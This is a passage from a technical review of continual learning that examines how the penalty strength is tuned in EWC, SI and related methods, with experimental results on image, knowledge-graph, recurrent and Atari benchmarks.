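Past the limit, the penalty pushes the weight far from the value it should protect, so the network can fail at both the old and the new task. In a replication that shares the original EWC paper's title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that very high values of λ sometimes made the loss diverge. They cross-validated values from 1 to 10,000 and found that 1,000 worked best, but their final experiments used 10,000 or 20,000, with a different batch size and no momentum.

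In a whole network, the direction with the highest curvature limits how large λ can be, so a few weights with extreme scores can restrict λ for all the others. In *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, Maltoni and Lomonaco found a long tail of high scores in a network that learned to recognise 50 household objects. They averaged the scores over tasks, clipped them at 0.001, and set the largest λ to 1/(η × the clipping value), which is 100,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. If one weight kept a score of 0.1, the rule would allow only 1,000.

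Maltoni and Lomonaco's rule keeps the product for the penalty at or below 1, which leaves some room for the new loss's own curvature. After the third task, only about one weight in a thousand was at the clipping value, which suggests that clipping lost little information. Without modifications of this kind, they could not get EWC or SI to both keep learning and limit forgetting adequately on this benchmark.

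*Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) replaces λF in the penalty with

λF / (1 + ηλF)

which can never exceed 1/η, so the penalty alone cannot overshoot. The formula amounts to calculating the penalty's pull at the weight's new position instead of its current one. A high curvature in the new loss can still break the limit. The formula also makes the largest scores nearly equal, and how nearly depends on the learning rate.

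The same paper recommends clipping the gradients of the new loss and the penalty separately before adding them. If the penalty's gradient is 1,000 times larger than the new loss's, clipping their sum shrinks the new task's contribution to almost nothing. Separate clipping preserves that contribution, but it also weakens the penalty when the weights are far from the anchor, where the penalty may matter most.

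The limit depends on the optimiser. With standard momentum β, the product must stay below 2(1 + β), so β = 0.9 raises the limit to 3.8. Adam's steps usually stay close to the learning rate, however large the gradients are, so an excessive λ is less likely to make the weights diverge. It can still leave them oscillating around the anchor while the new loss has little influence.

Lowering the learning rate restores stability but also slows learning in weights that the penalty barely affects. If a tenfold rise in λ requires a tenfold lower learning rate, a weight with an importance score of zero needs ten times as many steps to learn the same thing. With a fixed number of steps, this slowdown looks like a loss of plasticity caused by the penalty. A fair sweep therefore has to adjust the learning rate and training time along with λ.

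### Sweeps on knowledge graphs and recurrent networks

Even with the same code and data, the best λ can depend on how the data is divided into tasks. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) used 272,115 facts stored as triples, each linking two entities by a relation, such as "Paris", "capital of", "France". Their model, TransE, learns a vector for every entity and relation so that the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector.

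They split the facts into four tasks in two ways. One split gave each task its own relations, about 59 of the 237, and the other assigned facts at random. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking. The table gives means over five seeds, with forgetting in percentage points.

| λ | By relation: forgetting | By relation: final score | Random: forgetting | Random: final score |
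|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.6 | 0.206 | 2.8 | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.229 | 2.9 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.250 | 3.9 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.242 | 5.1 | 0.222 |

Jhajj and Lin describe λ = 10 as the best setting for the split by relation. It has the least forgetting, but λ = 1 has a higher final score in their table. As they report, EWC narrows the gap in forgetting between the two splits from 9.8 points to 1.8, but more than a quarter of that narrowing comes from EWC increasing forgetting on the random split. Every tested λ increased forgetting and lowered the final score on that split.

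One suggested explanation is that random tasks interfere less to begin with, so a strong penalty mostly prevents useful changes. This explains the lower final scores better than it explains the extra forgetting. The extra forgetting may occur because TransE depends on sums and differences of vectors. If a diagonal penalty holds one vector still while others move, the model can lose a fact it would have kept if all the fact's vectors had moved together.

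The scale of λ is also arbitrary here. TransE uses a margin loss that compares true and false facts, so its squared gradients are not a Fisher information and there is no theoretical reason to expect λ = 1. Comparisons that already satisfy the margin have zero gradient, so well-learned facts can contribute nothing to the importance scores. Jhajj and Lin also squared the gradients of batches of 256 rather than of single examples, which affects the scale too.

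Some problems appear to have no good strength setting. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) trained a network with 160 units to imitate four physical or mathematical systems in turn, three of them chaotic. After training, the network gets a starting point and then runs on its own output for 40,000 steps. The score measures how much the states the network visits differ from those of the real system, so lower is better, and values around 15 indicate failure.

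The table shows selected medians over five runs. Each entry gives the score just after learning a system and then the score after learning all four. The EWC medians leave out runs that diverged.

| Method and strength | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, λ = 2.3 | 0.02 → diverged | 0.24 → diverged | 0.54 → diverged | 0.71 |
| EWC, λ = 1,015 | 0.02 → 16.1 | 0.28 → 12.3 | 4.24 → 14.8 | 0.72 |
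| EWC, λ = 89,254 | 0.02 → 16.4 | 0.32 → 14.4 | 4.79 → 15.3 | 6.03 |
| SI, c = 0.01 | 0.02 → diverged | 1.06 → diverged | 7.60 → 15.3 | 4.28 |
| SI, c = 1 | 0.02 → 16.5 | 14.8 → 15.0 | 14.3 → 14.5 | 14.4 |
| SI, c = 300,000 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 15.0 → 15.0 | 15.3 → 15.3 | 14.7 |

EWC did not retain the first three systems at any tested λ, and at the highest λ it also learned the fourth poorly. SI could preserve the first system perfectly, but only at strengths that prevented it from learning any of the others. At c = 0.01, it already learned the second system worse than an unprotected network did, and still failed to retain the first. A second set of four systems gave much the same pattern.

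Running a network on its own output is a severe test because a small change in the weights can completely alter its long-term behaviour. Both methods did better when Hashemi and colleagues trained the same type of network on simulated cognitive tasks. When a wide sweep finds no good value, the penalty probably has the wrong shape, as with the diagonal scores that Ritter and colleagues could not balance at any λ.

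The failure also left little basis for tuning λ. Hashemi and colleagues used λ = 4,214 for the first set of systems and λ = 10 for the second, but every setting in their tables had an infinite median for the worst system. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the two problems from the 400-fold difference between these values.

### SI's strength and damping

SI's strength c also has a theoretical value of 1, at which the penalty weights old and new data equally. Zenke and colleagues used that value on only one of their three main benchmarks.

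| Benchmark | c | ξ | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 1 | 0.001 | 64 |
| Permuted MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 256 |
| Split CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | not stated | 256 |

In "Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence", Zenke et al. chose the strength setting, c, for permuted MNIST with a coarse search on held-out data. For the CIFAR sequence, they searched from 0.001 to 0.1 and used 0.1, the top of that range, so a larger value might have worked better. In a smaller experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, SI improved accuracy on the second task for values of c between 0.1 and 10.

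Zenke and colleagues chose values below 1 for c, the strength setting in Synaptic Intelligence, because gradient noise inflates the importance scores. Correcting for the inflation that Benzing measured on permuted MNIST would give a c of about 0.15, close to the 0.1 that Zenke and colleagues found.

The match is partly luck, because noise raises the scores but damping lowers them. A weight that moved by 0.05 during training gets a score 41 times smaller with ξ = 0.1 than with no damping, which would require a much larger c. Noise is a reason for c to be below 1, but the best value can't be predicted from it. Split MNIST used smaller batches, so its gradients were noisier, yet c = 1 worked well.

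The effects of c and ξ also overlap. If ξ is much larger than a weight's squared movement, the score is roughly the weight's contribution to the drop in the loss divided by ξ, so the penalty depends only on c/ξ. Benzing found that this was the case on permuted MNIST, so multiplying both settings by ten would change almost nothing there. If ξ is much smaller than the squared movement, only c matters. A sensible order is therefore to look at how far the weights moved, set ξ to decide how much protection the barely moved ones should get, and then search over c.

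The optimiser affects c more directly than it affects λ, because SI builds its scores from the training steps. With plain gradient descent, c should therefore be smaller when training is longer or the learning rate is higher. With Adam, c can stay the same when all losses are multiplied by 100, because Adam's steps are almost unchanged and SI's scores and the new loss both grow by a factor of 100.

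Starting from a pre-trained network can also make the first task's importance scores incomparable with later ones. Maltoni and Lomonaco scaled down the first task's SI scores because the network's weights changed more during that task, from their initial ImageNet values, than during later tasks. EWC didn't need this correction, since its scores depend only on the weights at the end of training.

### Choosing a strength without seeing the future

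Researchers usually choose λ by running the whole task sequence with several values and keeping the one with the best final average performance. Someone using the method in practice has to choose λ before the later tasks arrive, and usually has no old data to test on. If they had old data, they could use it for replay or joint training.

Even the rule for when to stop training can use data from earlier tasks. Loke and colleagues stopped training on each task when error rose on a validation set that included the test sets of all earlier tasks. Training on most tasks then lasted only about two epochs, because the network had begun to forget earlier tasks rather than overfit. Such a rule also limits forgetting in the unpenalised baseline, which can hide the benefit of EWC, so they added runs with a fixed ten epochs per task.

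In their 2021 survey of continual learning methods, De Lange and colleagues choose the strength using only the new task's data. They first fine-tune a copy of the network without protection to find the best accuracy it can reach on the new task. They then train with a high strength. If accuracy on the new task falls short of the fine-tuned copy's by more than a set margin, they lower the strength and try again. This finds the strongest protection that still allows acceptable learning of the new task.

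In their 2019 paper on the replay method A-GEM, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues instead set aside the first few tasks for tuning. The learner can go through these tasks any number of times, but must then keep the chosen settings fixed and go through the remaining tasks only once. This imitates a developer who tunes a system before releasing it. The approach works only if the later tasks resemble the early ones.

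In Jhajj and Lin's results, whether EWC at λ = 10 beats fine-tuning depends on how the tasks are split. EWC scores 0.242 against fine-tuning's 0.206 on tasks split by relation, but 0.222 against 0.277 on random tasks.

Their figures also allow a rough test of De Lange and colleagues' procedure. If the final score is an average over all four tasks, adding three-quarters of the forgetting to it gives the average score just after learning each task.

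| λ | By relation: score just after learning | Random: score just after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.260 |

With a margin of 5%, the procedure would accept λ = 10 for the split by relation and lower it to 0.1 for the random split. Both choices are within 0.01 of the best final score. With a margin of 20%, it would accept λ = 10 for both splits and perform badly on the random tasks. These results are approximate, since the real procedure would choose a separate λ for each task. The procedure thus replaces the choice of λ with a choice of margin. The margin is easier to interpret and does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it still determines how much plasticity to give up.

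Tuning λ on early tasks is also a problem when importance scores accumulate. A value that works for three tasks may constrain the weights too much by the twentieth, unless the later tasks need the extra protection. Decaying the scores can limit their growth, but then the decay factor γ also needs tuning.

Using separate validation and test data avoids a different bias, which comes from picking the configuration that happened to do best on the test data. Wiest's normalised scores beat ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R by 3.5 points when he compared the best configurations found. The margin fell to the 2.0 points given earlier when he chose λ on validation data and used the test data once. The evaluations differed in other ways, so selection may not account for the whole drop. Choosing λ this way for the best final average still requires validation data from every task.

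### Narrowing the search

A program can remove most of the arbitrary differences in scale before it searches for λ. While the old data are still available, it can add small, independent random changes to the weights and measure the average rise in the old loss. At an optimum, this rise should equal the average EWC penalty for the same changes at λ = 1. If the rise is 128 times the penalty, the scores are 128 times too small, and the search should start at λ = 128. The interactions between weights cancel on average, so the test works even though EWC ignores them. The test uses no future data, but it cannot correct the ranking of the weights or show how the old loss behaves after a large change.

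From there, steps of about a factor of ten are fine enough for a first search. In the earlier example with two weights, a λ ten times too high did much less damage than one ten times too low, because only one of the weights mattered much to the old task. With many past tasks or widely shared weights, setting λ too high could do more damage than setting it too low.

If the best strength is at the edge of the range tested, the search should continue past it, after checking that the learning rate is low enough for the higher strengths. Accuracy just after training on each task is worth recording at every setting, alongside forgetting. Low accuracy at that point means the penalty or the optimiser prevented learning, while a later drop means the protection against forgetting failed.

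## Controlled experiments on artificial task sequences

Much of the evidence on EWC and SI comes from task sequences that researchers build by splitting or altering a standard image dataset. This lets them control how much the data change, when they change and what the network must predict. The papers that introduced the two methods reported little forgetting on such sequences. Later experiments on the same images found retention ranging from near-perfect to none, depending on the setting.

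### EWC on rearranged pixels

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Rearranging the pixels does not change the meaning of the ten labels, so no task needs its own output layer. The architecture of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement is as hard to learn as the original.

In the main comparison, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units trained on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes through each. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task began falling when training on the second started and continued to fall. A uniform penalty preserved much more of the accuracy on the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks while retaining the old ones.

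This comparison is weak on its own because Kirkpatrick and colleagues show only one strength for the uniform penalty. With a weaker penalty, the network would have learned more and forgotten more. Their list of settings also omits λ, which sets the penalty's strength. Benzing later reported accuracies of about 88% for a uniform penalty and 97% for EWC after ten tasks, which suggests that the importance scores account for much of the benefit.

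On longer sequences, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and had earlier achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for dropout and decided when to stop training using validation data from every task so far, which requires keeping old data. Dropout still did not scale to more tasks, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

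They also examined whether EWC gives each task its own weights or reuses the same ones. They scaled the Fisher scores of two tasks, f and g, so that each set sums to 1. For diagonal scores, their measure reduces to

overlap = Σᵢ √(fᵢ gᵢ)

The overlap is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and 0 when no weight matters to both tasks. It can be fairly high even when the tasks rely mostly on different weights. For example, if two weights split the importance 0.9 to 0.1 for one task and 0.1 to 0.9 for the other, the overlap is 0.6.

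Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a network with six hidden layers to measure the overlap between the weights that matter for each of two tasks. Rearranging only an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, about 8% of its pixels, left the overlap high in every layer. Rearranging a 26 × 26 square, about 86% of the pixels, lowered it in the early layers, but both tasks still used the layers near the output. This makes sense because the network needs new weights to decode rearranged pixels but can reuse the ones that lead to the ten labels. The result does not show that EWC caused this division, because they did not report the overlap for a network trained without EWC.

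### SI on digits and photographs

Zenke and colleagues compared protected and unprotected networks using SI's own measure, which is how much each weight contributes to the drop in the loss. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units and one shared output layer on ten permuted MNIST tasks, recorded each weight's contribution for each task, and correlated these contributions between tasks.

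In the first layer, the weights' contributions to different tasks were uncorrelated with or without SI, as expected when the tasks' pixel patterns are unrelated. In the second hidden layer, the contributions became more correlated as a network without SI learned more tasks, but SI kept them largely uncorrelated. SI therefore seems to make the network learn new tasks with weights that had contributed little to earlier ones.

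This is compatible with the high Fisher overlap near the output, because a weight that the penalty holds in place can have a high Fisher score on both tasks and still contribute almost nothing to learning the second.

SI kept accuracy high on all ten tasks, slightly below that of a network trained on all of them together. Zenke and colleagues describe the result as comparable to EWC's, but they copied the EWC curve from the original EWC paper, which used different networks and settings. Benzing later compared the two methods directly and found that they performed almost equally well.

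The other two benchmarks gave each task its own output layer, which makes them task-incremental. On split MNIST, an unprotected network's average accuracy on the first two pairs of digits had fallen to chance by the end of the sequence, while a network trained with SI lost only a little accuracy.

The more demanding benchmark began with all of CIFAR-10 and continued with five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. A convolutional network trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 before moving on to the other tasks. Without protection, the older a task was, the lower its accuracy. With SI, accuracy was similar across tasks, and higher than without protection on every task except the last. SI also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on a single task, except on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class.

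SI beat networks that had only one task to learn, a result that preventing forgetting cannot explain. The single-task networks did better on their training images but worse on validation images, so they had overfitted. The SI network started from features it had learned on earlier tasks, and its penalty limited how closely it could fit a small new dataset.

A smaller experiment split CIFAR-10 into two halves. SI scored about 4.5 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on the second half, which the network had just learned and had no time to forget. Zenke and colleagues attribute this to better transfer from the first half. They did not test a uniform penalty, which might have produced a similar gain, so part of SI's advantage on CIFAR may come from ordinary regularisation.

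### The same images in three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias ran split and permuted MNIST in all three incremental settings. They used the same network design for nearly every method, repeated each experiment 20 times, and chose the strength of each penalty with a grid search. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks, and its class-incremental version had 100 classes because the network had to classify each image by both its digit and its pixel permutation.

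The comparison includes learning without forgetting (LwF), a form of distillation that uses the new task's images. It also includes generative replay, in which a second network learns to produce imitations of old images. In the version shown here, an earlier copy of the classifier labels these imitations with its predicted probabilities. The figures are average final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Split: task | Split: domain | Split: class | Permuted: task | Permuted: domain | Permuted: class |
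|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

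In the task-incremental setting, all three weight penalties came close to joint training on split MNIST. Several earlier papers had reported poor results for EWC on this problem. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute the difference to their λ, which was several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients, and with them the Fisher information, almost vanish by the end of training. Their code also computed the Fisher information using only the most likely label for each image, which shrinks it further when the network is confident.

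In the domain-incremental setting, EWC reached 94.3% on permuted MNIST but only 64.0% on split MNIST. Its split MNIST score was 4.7 points above fine-tuning's, but both scores have standard errors of about 2 points, so EWC may not have helped there. In the class-incremental version of split MNIST, none of the three penalties improved on fine-tuning.

Providing the task identity made little difference on permuted MNIST, because most methods used it only to select an output layer. It should be more useful near the input, since the tasks differ in the order of their pixels. To test this, van de Ven and Tolias combined each method with a scheme that switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task, and accuracy improved for every method.

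### Why the same penalty works in one setting and fails in another

Much of the difference comes from which classes the network has to tell apart and whether those classes appear together in training. On split MNIST, only five pairs of digits do, whatever the setting. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training that EWC closed.

| Setting on split MNIST | Pairs the network must tell apart | Pairs that appear together | Gap closed by EWC |
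|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 5 | 5 | 92% |
| Domain-incremental | 25 | 5 | 12% |
| Class-incremental | 45 | 5 | 0% |

In the task-incremental setting, the network is told which pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. Each pair also has its own output weights, which do not change during training on later pairs, so the penalty has to protect only the hidden layers.

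In the domain-incremental setting, the same output must classify 0 as even and 9 as odd, although no batch contains both. A network that has seen only 0 and 1 might learn that round shapes are even. Its training data include no 9s to contradict this rule, and EWC then protects the weights that implement it. Joint training reaches 98.4%, so one set of weights can handle all the digits. But those weights depend on distinctions between digits from different pairs, and importance scores computed on one pair at a time contain no information about these distinctions.

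Permuted MNIST avoids most of this difficulty. All ten digits appear in every task, and images from different tasks have unrelated pixel patterns, so the network can learn to decode a new arrangement with relatively little interference. Even fine-tuning keeps 78.5%, and EWC closes 83% of the remaining gap to joint training.

An additional problem in the class-incremental setting is that the output weights for a new class played no part in earlier predictions. Their importance scores are therefore zero, and no value of λ can hold them in place. During the last task of split MNIST, every image is an 8 or a 9, so the network can lower its loss considerably by raising the outputs for those two digits on all images.

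Suppose the network gives the correct digit a logit of 5 for an image of a 0, and training raises the logits for 8 and 9 to 10 on every image. The network then classifies the 0 as an 8 or a 9 with a probability above 99%, even if none of its old weights have changed. If this happens to all the old digits, accuracy falls to about 20%, as it did in the experiment.

Replay keeps the network from labelling old digits as new ones by mixing old digits into each batch, so that a high output for 8 on an image of a 0 raises the loss. On class-incremental permuted MNIST, networks trained with the penalties reached 25% to 34% accuracy, while a network that recognised only the latest task would score 10%. Some old predictions may survive because weights tuned to a new pixel arrangement respond less strongly to images in an old one.

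### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (CVPR 2026) argue that EWC fails because its importance scores vanish when the network is confident and correct.

They find a different fault in memory aware synapses (MAS). Their version uses the length ‖z‖ of the logit vector z rather than its square, so the score is

Ωᵢ = E | ∂‖z‖ / ∂θᵢ |

The derivative of ‖z‖ with respect to the logit of class k is zₖ/‖z‖, so a large negative logit counts as much as a large positive one. A class with a very negative logit has almost no chance of being chosen, even if its weights change moderately. Liu and Chang call protecting such weights redundant and say it hinders new learning.

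An invented three-class example shows how reversing the logits changes EWC's scores. The last three columns give the factor in each score that depends on the logits. This factor multiplies the sensitivity of that class's logit to the weight.

| Class | Logit | Probability | EWC | MAS | Logit reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 99.75% | 0.000006 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Second most likely | 0 | 0.25% | 0.000006 | 0 | 0.000006 |
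| Least likely | −6 | 0.0006% | almost 0 | 0.71 | 0.995 |

Reversal restores protection for the correct class, but here it protects the least likely class almost as strongly, which is the fault it was meant to avoid. Liu and Chang argue that the wrong classes contribute little after reversal, but the reversed probabilities must sum to 1, so when the correct class has almost no probability, the wrong classes share nearly all of it. The problem is minor if many wrong classes have similar logits, because each gets a small share, but if one logit is clearly the lowest, that class gets most of the probability.

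Liu and Chang measured less extreme scores on CIFAR-100. They added up the final layer's scores for each of five output classes over the training images of one class.

| Final-layer score | EWC | MAS | Logit reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.219 | 25.48 | 41.38 |
| Four other classes together | 0.170 | 51.31 | 25.48 |
| Correct class's share | 56% | 33% | 62% |

Reversal concentrates protection on the correct class more than MAS does, but ordinary EWC gives that class almost the same share as reversal. In this sample, reversal and ordinary EWC differ mainly in the size of the total, which is 172 times larger for reversal.

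### Results on photographs and on language with images

Liu and Chang compared the methods in the class-incremental setting, without storing old images. The table gives final accuracy after ten tasks of ten classes each, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-Subset contains 100 classes of larger photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Online EWC | 17.5% | 12.8% |
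| SI | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| MAS | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Logit reversal | 29.4% | 35.0% |

A network that recognised only the last ten classes could score at most 10%, so EWC and SI appear to have retained almost nothing from earlier tasks. The gap was larger when the first task contained half the classes. On CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of the next ten, logit reversal reached 44.9% and EWC 11.5%.

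On the ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks, Liu and Chang's method had an accuracy of 49.6% in a single run, averaged over all stages of training. EWC reached 27.3%. PASS and FeTrIL, two other methods that store no old images, both reached about 52%, and Liu and Chang do not present their own method as the best available.

Their code probably explains why a penalty can work in this setting. They built it on the PyCIL library, whose EWC implementation computes the loss on a new task over the new classes only. If they kept this feature, training does not push the new classes' outputs above those of the old classes, which removes the failure described above. The network still never learns to compare old classes directly with new ones.

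They also tested logit reversal on ViLT, a pre-trained model that takes images and text. The model learned four tasks in the order shown. Each entry gives its accuracy on a task just after learning that task and again after learning all four.

| Task | EWC | Logit reversal |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: answer a question about an image | 67.9% → 18.7% | 67.7% → 33.6% |
| NLVR2: judge a statement about two photographs | 72.9% → 52.1% | 72.8% → 66.5% |
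| SNLI-VE: judge whether an image supports a statement | 74.6% → 41.8% | 74.6% → 50.9% |
| VCR: choose an answer that requires common sense | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| Average after all four | 43.0% | 52.6% |

Guessing gives 50% on NLVR2, so EWC lost 91% of what the model had learned there and logit reversal lost 27%. Both versions forgot a great deal of VQAv2. With logit reversal, VQAv2 accuracy fell to 43.3% after the second task, recovered to 54.3% after the third, and then fell to 33.6%. The third task probably restored some skills that VQAv2 also uses.

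### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Liu and Chang report a sweep of λ only for their own method and do not say how they chose the penalty strengths for EWC, online EWC, SI or MAS. These results therefore do not show that reversal ranks the weights better.

Their pseudocode squares the average gradient of each batch, the shortcut that van de Ven identified in PyCIL. This won't necessarily lower EWC's accuracy much if λ is retuned, but it can shrink ordinary scores far more than reversed ones. After training, ordinary gradients mostly cancel within a batch, while the average reversed gradient can still be substantial because the network has not minimised the reversed loss.

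Suppose a weight's ordinary gradients have mean 0 and variance 1. Using batches of 128 reduces its score from 1 to 0.008. If its reversed gradients have mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, the score also starts at 1 but falls only to 0.64. In a comparison at the same λ, the reversed version would then protect this weight about 80 times as strongly, simply because of the batching.

If the 172-fold difference in the final layer held throughout the network, ordinary EWC would need a λ of roughly 2 to 3 million to match the total protection that logit reversal gives at its best λ values of 10,000 to 20,000. This rough estimate uses images from only one class, but it suggests that EWC with a typical λ could leave the network almost unprotected. EWC's final accuracy of about 10% is what we would expect from an unprotected network.

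The ViLT results fit the same explanation. Liu and Chang kept the training settings from an existing benchmark, and if these included a single λ for both versions, the reversed scores made the penalty much stronger. EWC forgot more than logit reversal but learned each new task equally well, to within 0.2 points, so a larger λ might have reduced its forgetting with little harm to new learning.

Scale may not explain the whole difference, because the total MAS score in the final-layer sample was slightly larger than the reversed total, yet MAS was less accurate on both image datasets. Reversal might rank weights better than MAS, although the two methods could also have used different values of λ. However, ordinary EWC beat logit reversal in Wiest's comparison on ImageNet-R. A convincing test would sweep λ over several orders of magnitude for every method. For now, the evidence supports logit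 reversal as a convenient way to get usable scores from a very confident network, but not as a generally better measure of importance.

### From artificial sequences to real drift

Failures on these sequences are often more informative than successes. EWC and SI fail on class-incremental split MNIST even though joint training succeeds, so the cause cannot be difficult images or a lack of capacity. Their success on permuted MNIST, however, could depend on features of the benchmark that real data lack.

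Every permuted task has the same size and difficulty and contains all ten labels, so their scores are likely to have similar scales. This makes a single λ easier to find. With real data, one period may have ten times as many examples as another, or include a class that has become rare.

Random rearrangement also removes any resemblance between the inputs of different tasks, whereas under gradual drift, inputs from consecutive periods look alike. This can change which method works best. LwF beat EWC by 7.5 points on domain-incremental split MNIST, where old and new digits share many shapes. On permuted MNIST, LwF scored 5.9 points below fine-tuning, presumably because an old network's outputs on rearranged images contain little useful information. Permuted MNIST may therefore make weight penalties look better, relative to distillation, than they would on real drift.

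Artificial sequences also provide the clear task boundaries that EWC and SI rely on. Van de Ven and Tolias wrote in 2019 that their three settings no longer apply when the data change gradually, and that training can then no longer make repeated passes through randomly mixed data from one task. Their later paper with Tuytelaars extended the framework to gradual change. Success with given boundaries therefore does not show whether a program could find suitable ones itself.

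Simple images can also favour generative replay, because a convincing digit is much easier to generate than a convincing street scene. Van de Ven and Tolias leave open how well generative replay would work on more complicated data. Storing real images avoids this problem. In their experiments, iCaRL, which keeps up to 2,000 old images, reached 94.6% on class-incremental split MNIST.

The original EWC experiment rearranged pixels within squares of two sizes. A researcher could create a sequence closer to gradual drift by enlarging the square slightly with each task, so that neighbouring tasks remain similar while the first and last differ greatly. Changing the size of each increase would adjust the speed of drift.

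## What protection costs new learning in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a video game. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions, determines which situations it encounters and therefore which data it learns from. A strong penalty on weight changes can slow this learning in two ways. It resists the changes needed for a new game, and it can keep the policy so close to its old behaviour that the agent may never reach the situations it needs to learn from. A classifier avoids the second problem because it receives every labelled image of a new task, however strong the penalty.

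The data also shift within a single task, because the agent meets new situations as it improves. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, argue that this feedback makes reinforcement learning especially prone to loss of plasticity. The feedback also makes poor learning harder to diagnose, since the network may be unable to learn or the agent may never have collected useful experience.

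### Ten Atari games in one network

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, drawn from 19 that an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) can learn to play at human level. A DQN estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent played one game at a time in random order and returned to the same games several times. The researchers regularly measured its score on all ten games, without training it during these tests.

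"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks" tests EWC on an agent that learns ten Atari games. Each game's score is scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level, then capped at 1, and the ten scores are added up. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, but its total remained below that of ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

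The agent had other help besides the penalty. A recognition system kept a simple statistical model of the screen for each game and started a new one when no existing model fit recent frames well. Giving the agent the true game labels instead improved its total score only modestly. The agent also kept a separate buffer of recent play for each game it had identified. Its network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN.

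Each layer also had some parameters of its own for every game. For game c, unit i computed

yᵢ = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢᶜ) gᵢᶜ

All games shared the weights W, but each had its own biases b and gains g. A gain near zero switches a unit off for one game and leaves it available to the others, so these parameters can separate the games without any penalty. Switching off different units for each task also helped on permuted MNIST.

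The EWC penalty seems to have contributed to the agent's scores. Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied it only to games with at least 20 million frames of play, and the scores with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to those protected games. But they report no run with the penalty but without the game-specific parameters or the separate buffers, so the experiment supports EWC as one part of a larger system and doesn't show how well the penalty would work alone. The total score also combines retention, relearning and new learning, so it doesn't show how much EWC slowed the agent's learning on an unfamiliar game.

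### Adding noise to the weights

To find out why EWC fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the Fisher information identifies the weights that matter. They trained an agent on a single game and then added random noise to its weights while it played. The noise took one of three forms:

- equal noise on all weights
- more noise on weights with low Fisher scores
- noise only in directions where the Fisher was zero

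In every game, the second form harmed agents' performance less than the first, so the diagonal Fisher does carry information about importance. The third form did as much damage as the second. It should have done none, because a zero score means that small changes do not affect the network's output.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that EWC is overconfident that some weights are unimportant. Inactive units could be one reason. If a unit outputs zero on all the sampled frames, its incoming weights have zero gradient, so EWC doesn't protect them, but a large enough change to those weights could switch the unit on and disrupt play.

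This error also affects new learning, because raising λ to reduce forgetting only stiffens the weights that already have protection.

### Learning a new game after old ones

Schwarz and colleagues measured more directly how much protection impairs new learning. They trained networks on one to five Atari games and then on a new one, and compared the score on the new game with that of a network trained on it from scratch. The table gives the first score as a percentage of the second.

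| Earlier games | Fine-tuning | EWC | Online EWC | Progress and compress, same network reused | Progress and compress, network re-initialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 55 | 53 | 131 | 127 |
| 2 | 125 | 53 | 53 | 127 | 129 |
| 3 | 117 | 53 | 49 | 114 | 125 |
| 4 | 105 | 50 | 50 | 106 | 129 |
| 5 | 98 | 54 | 57 | 101 | 128 |

Both versions of EWC lost about half the score. Schwarz and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulating penalties constrain the weights too much. The table does not really support that explanation. The loss is as large after one earlier game as after five, so the penalty from a single game was already too strong.

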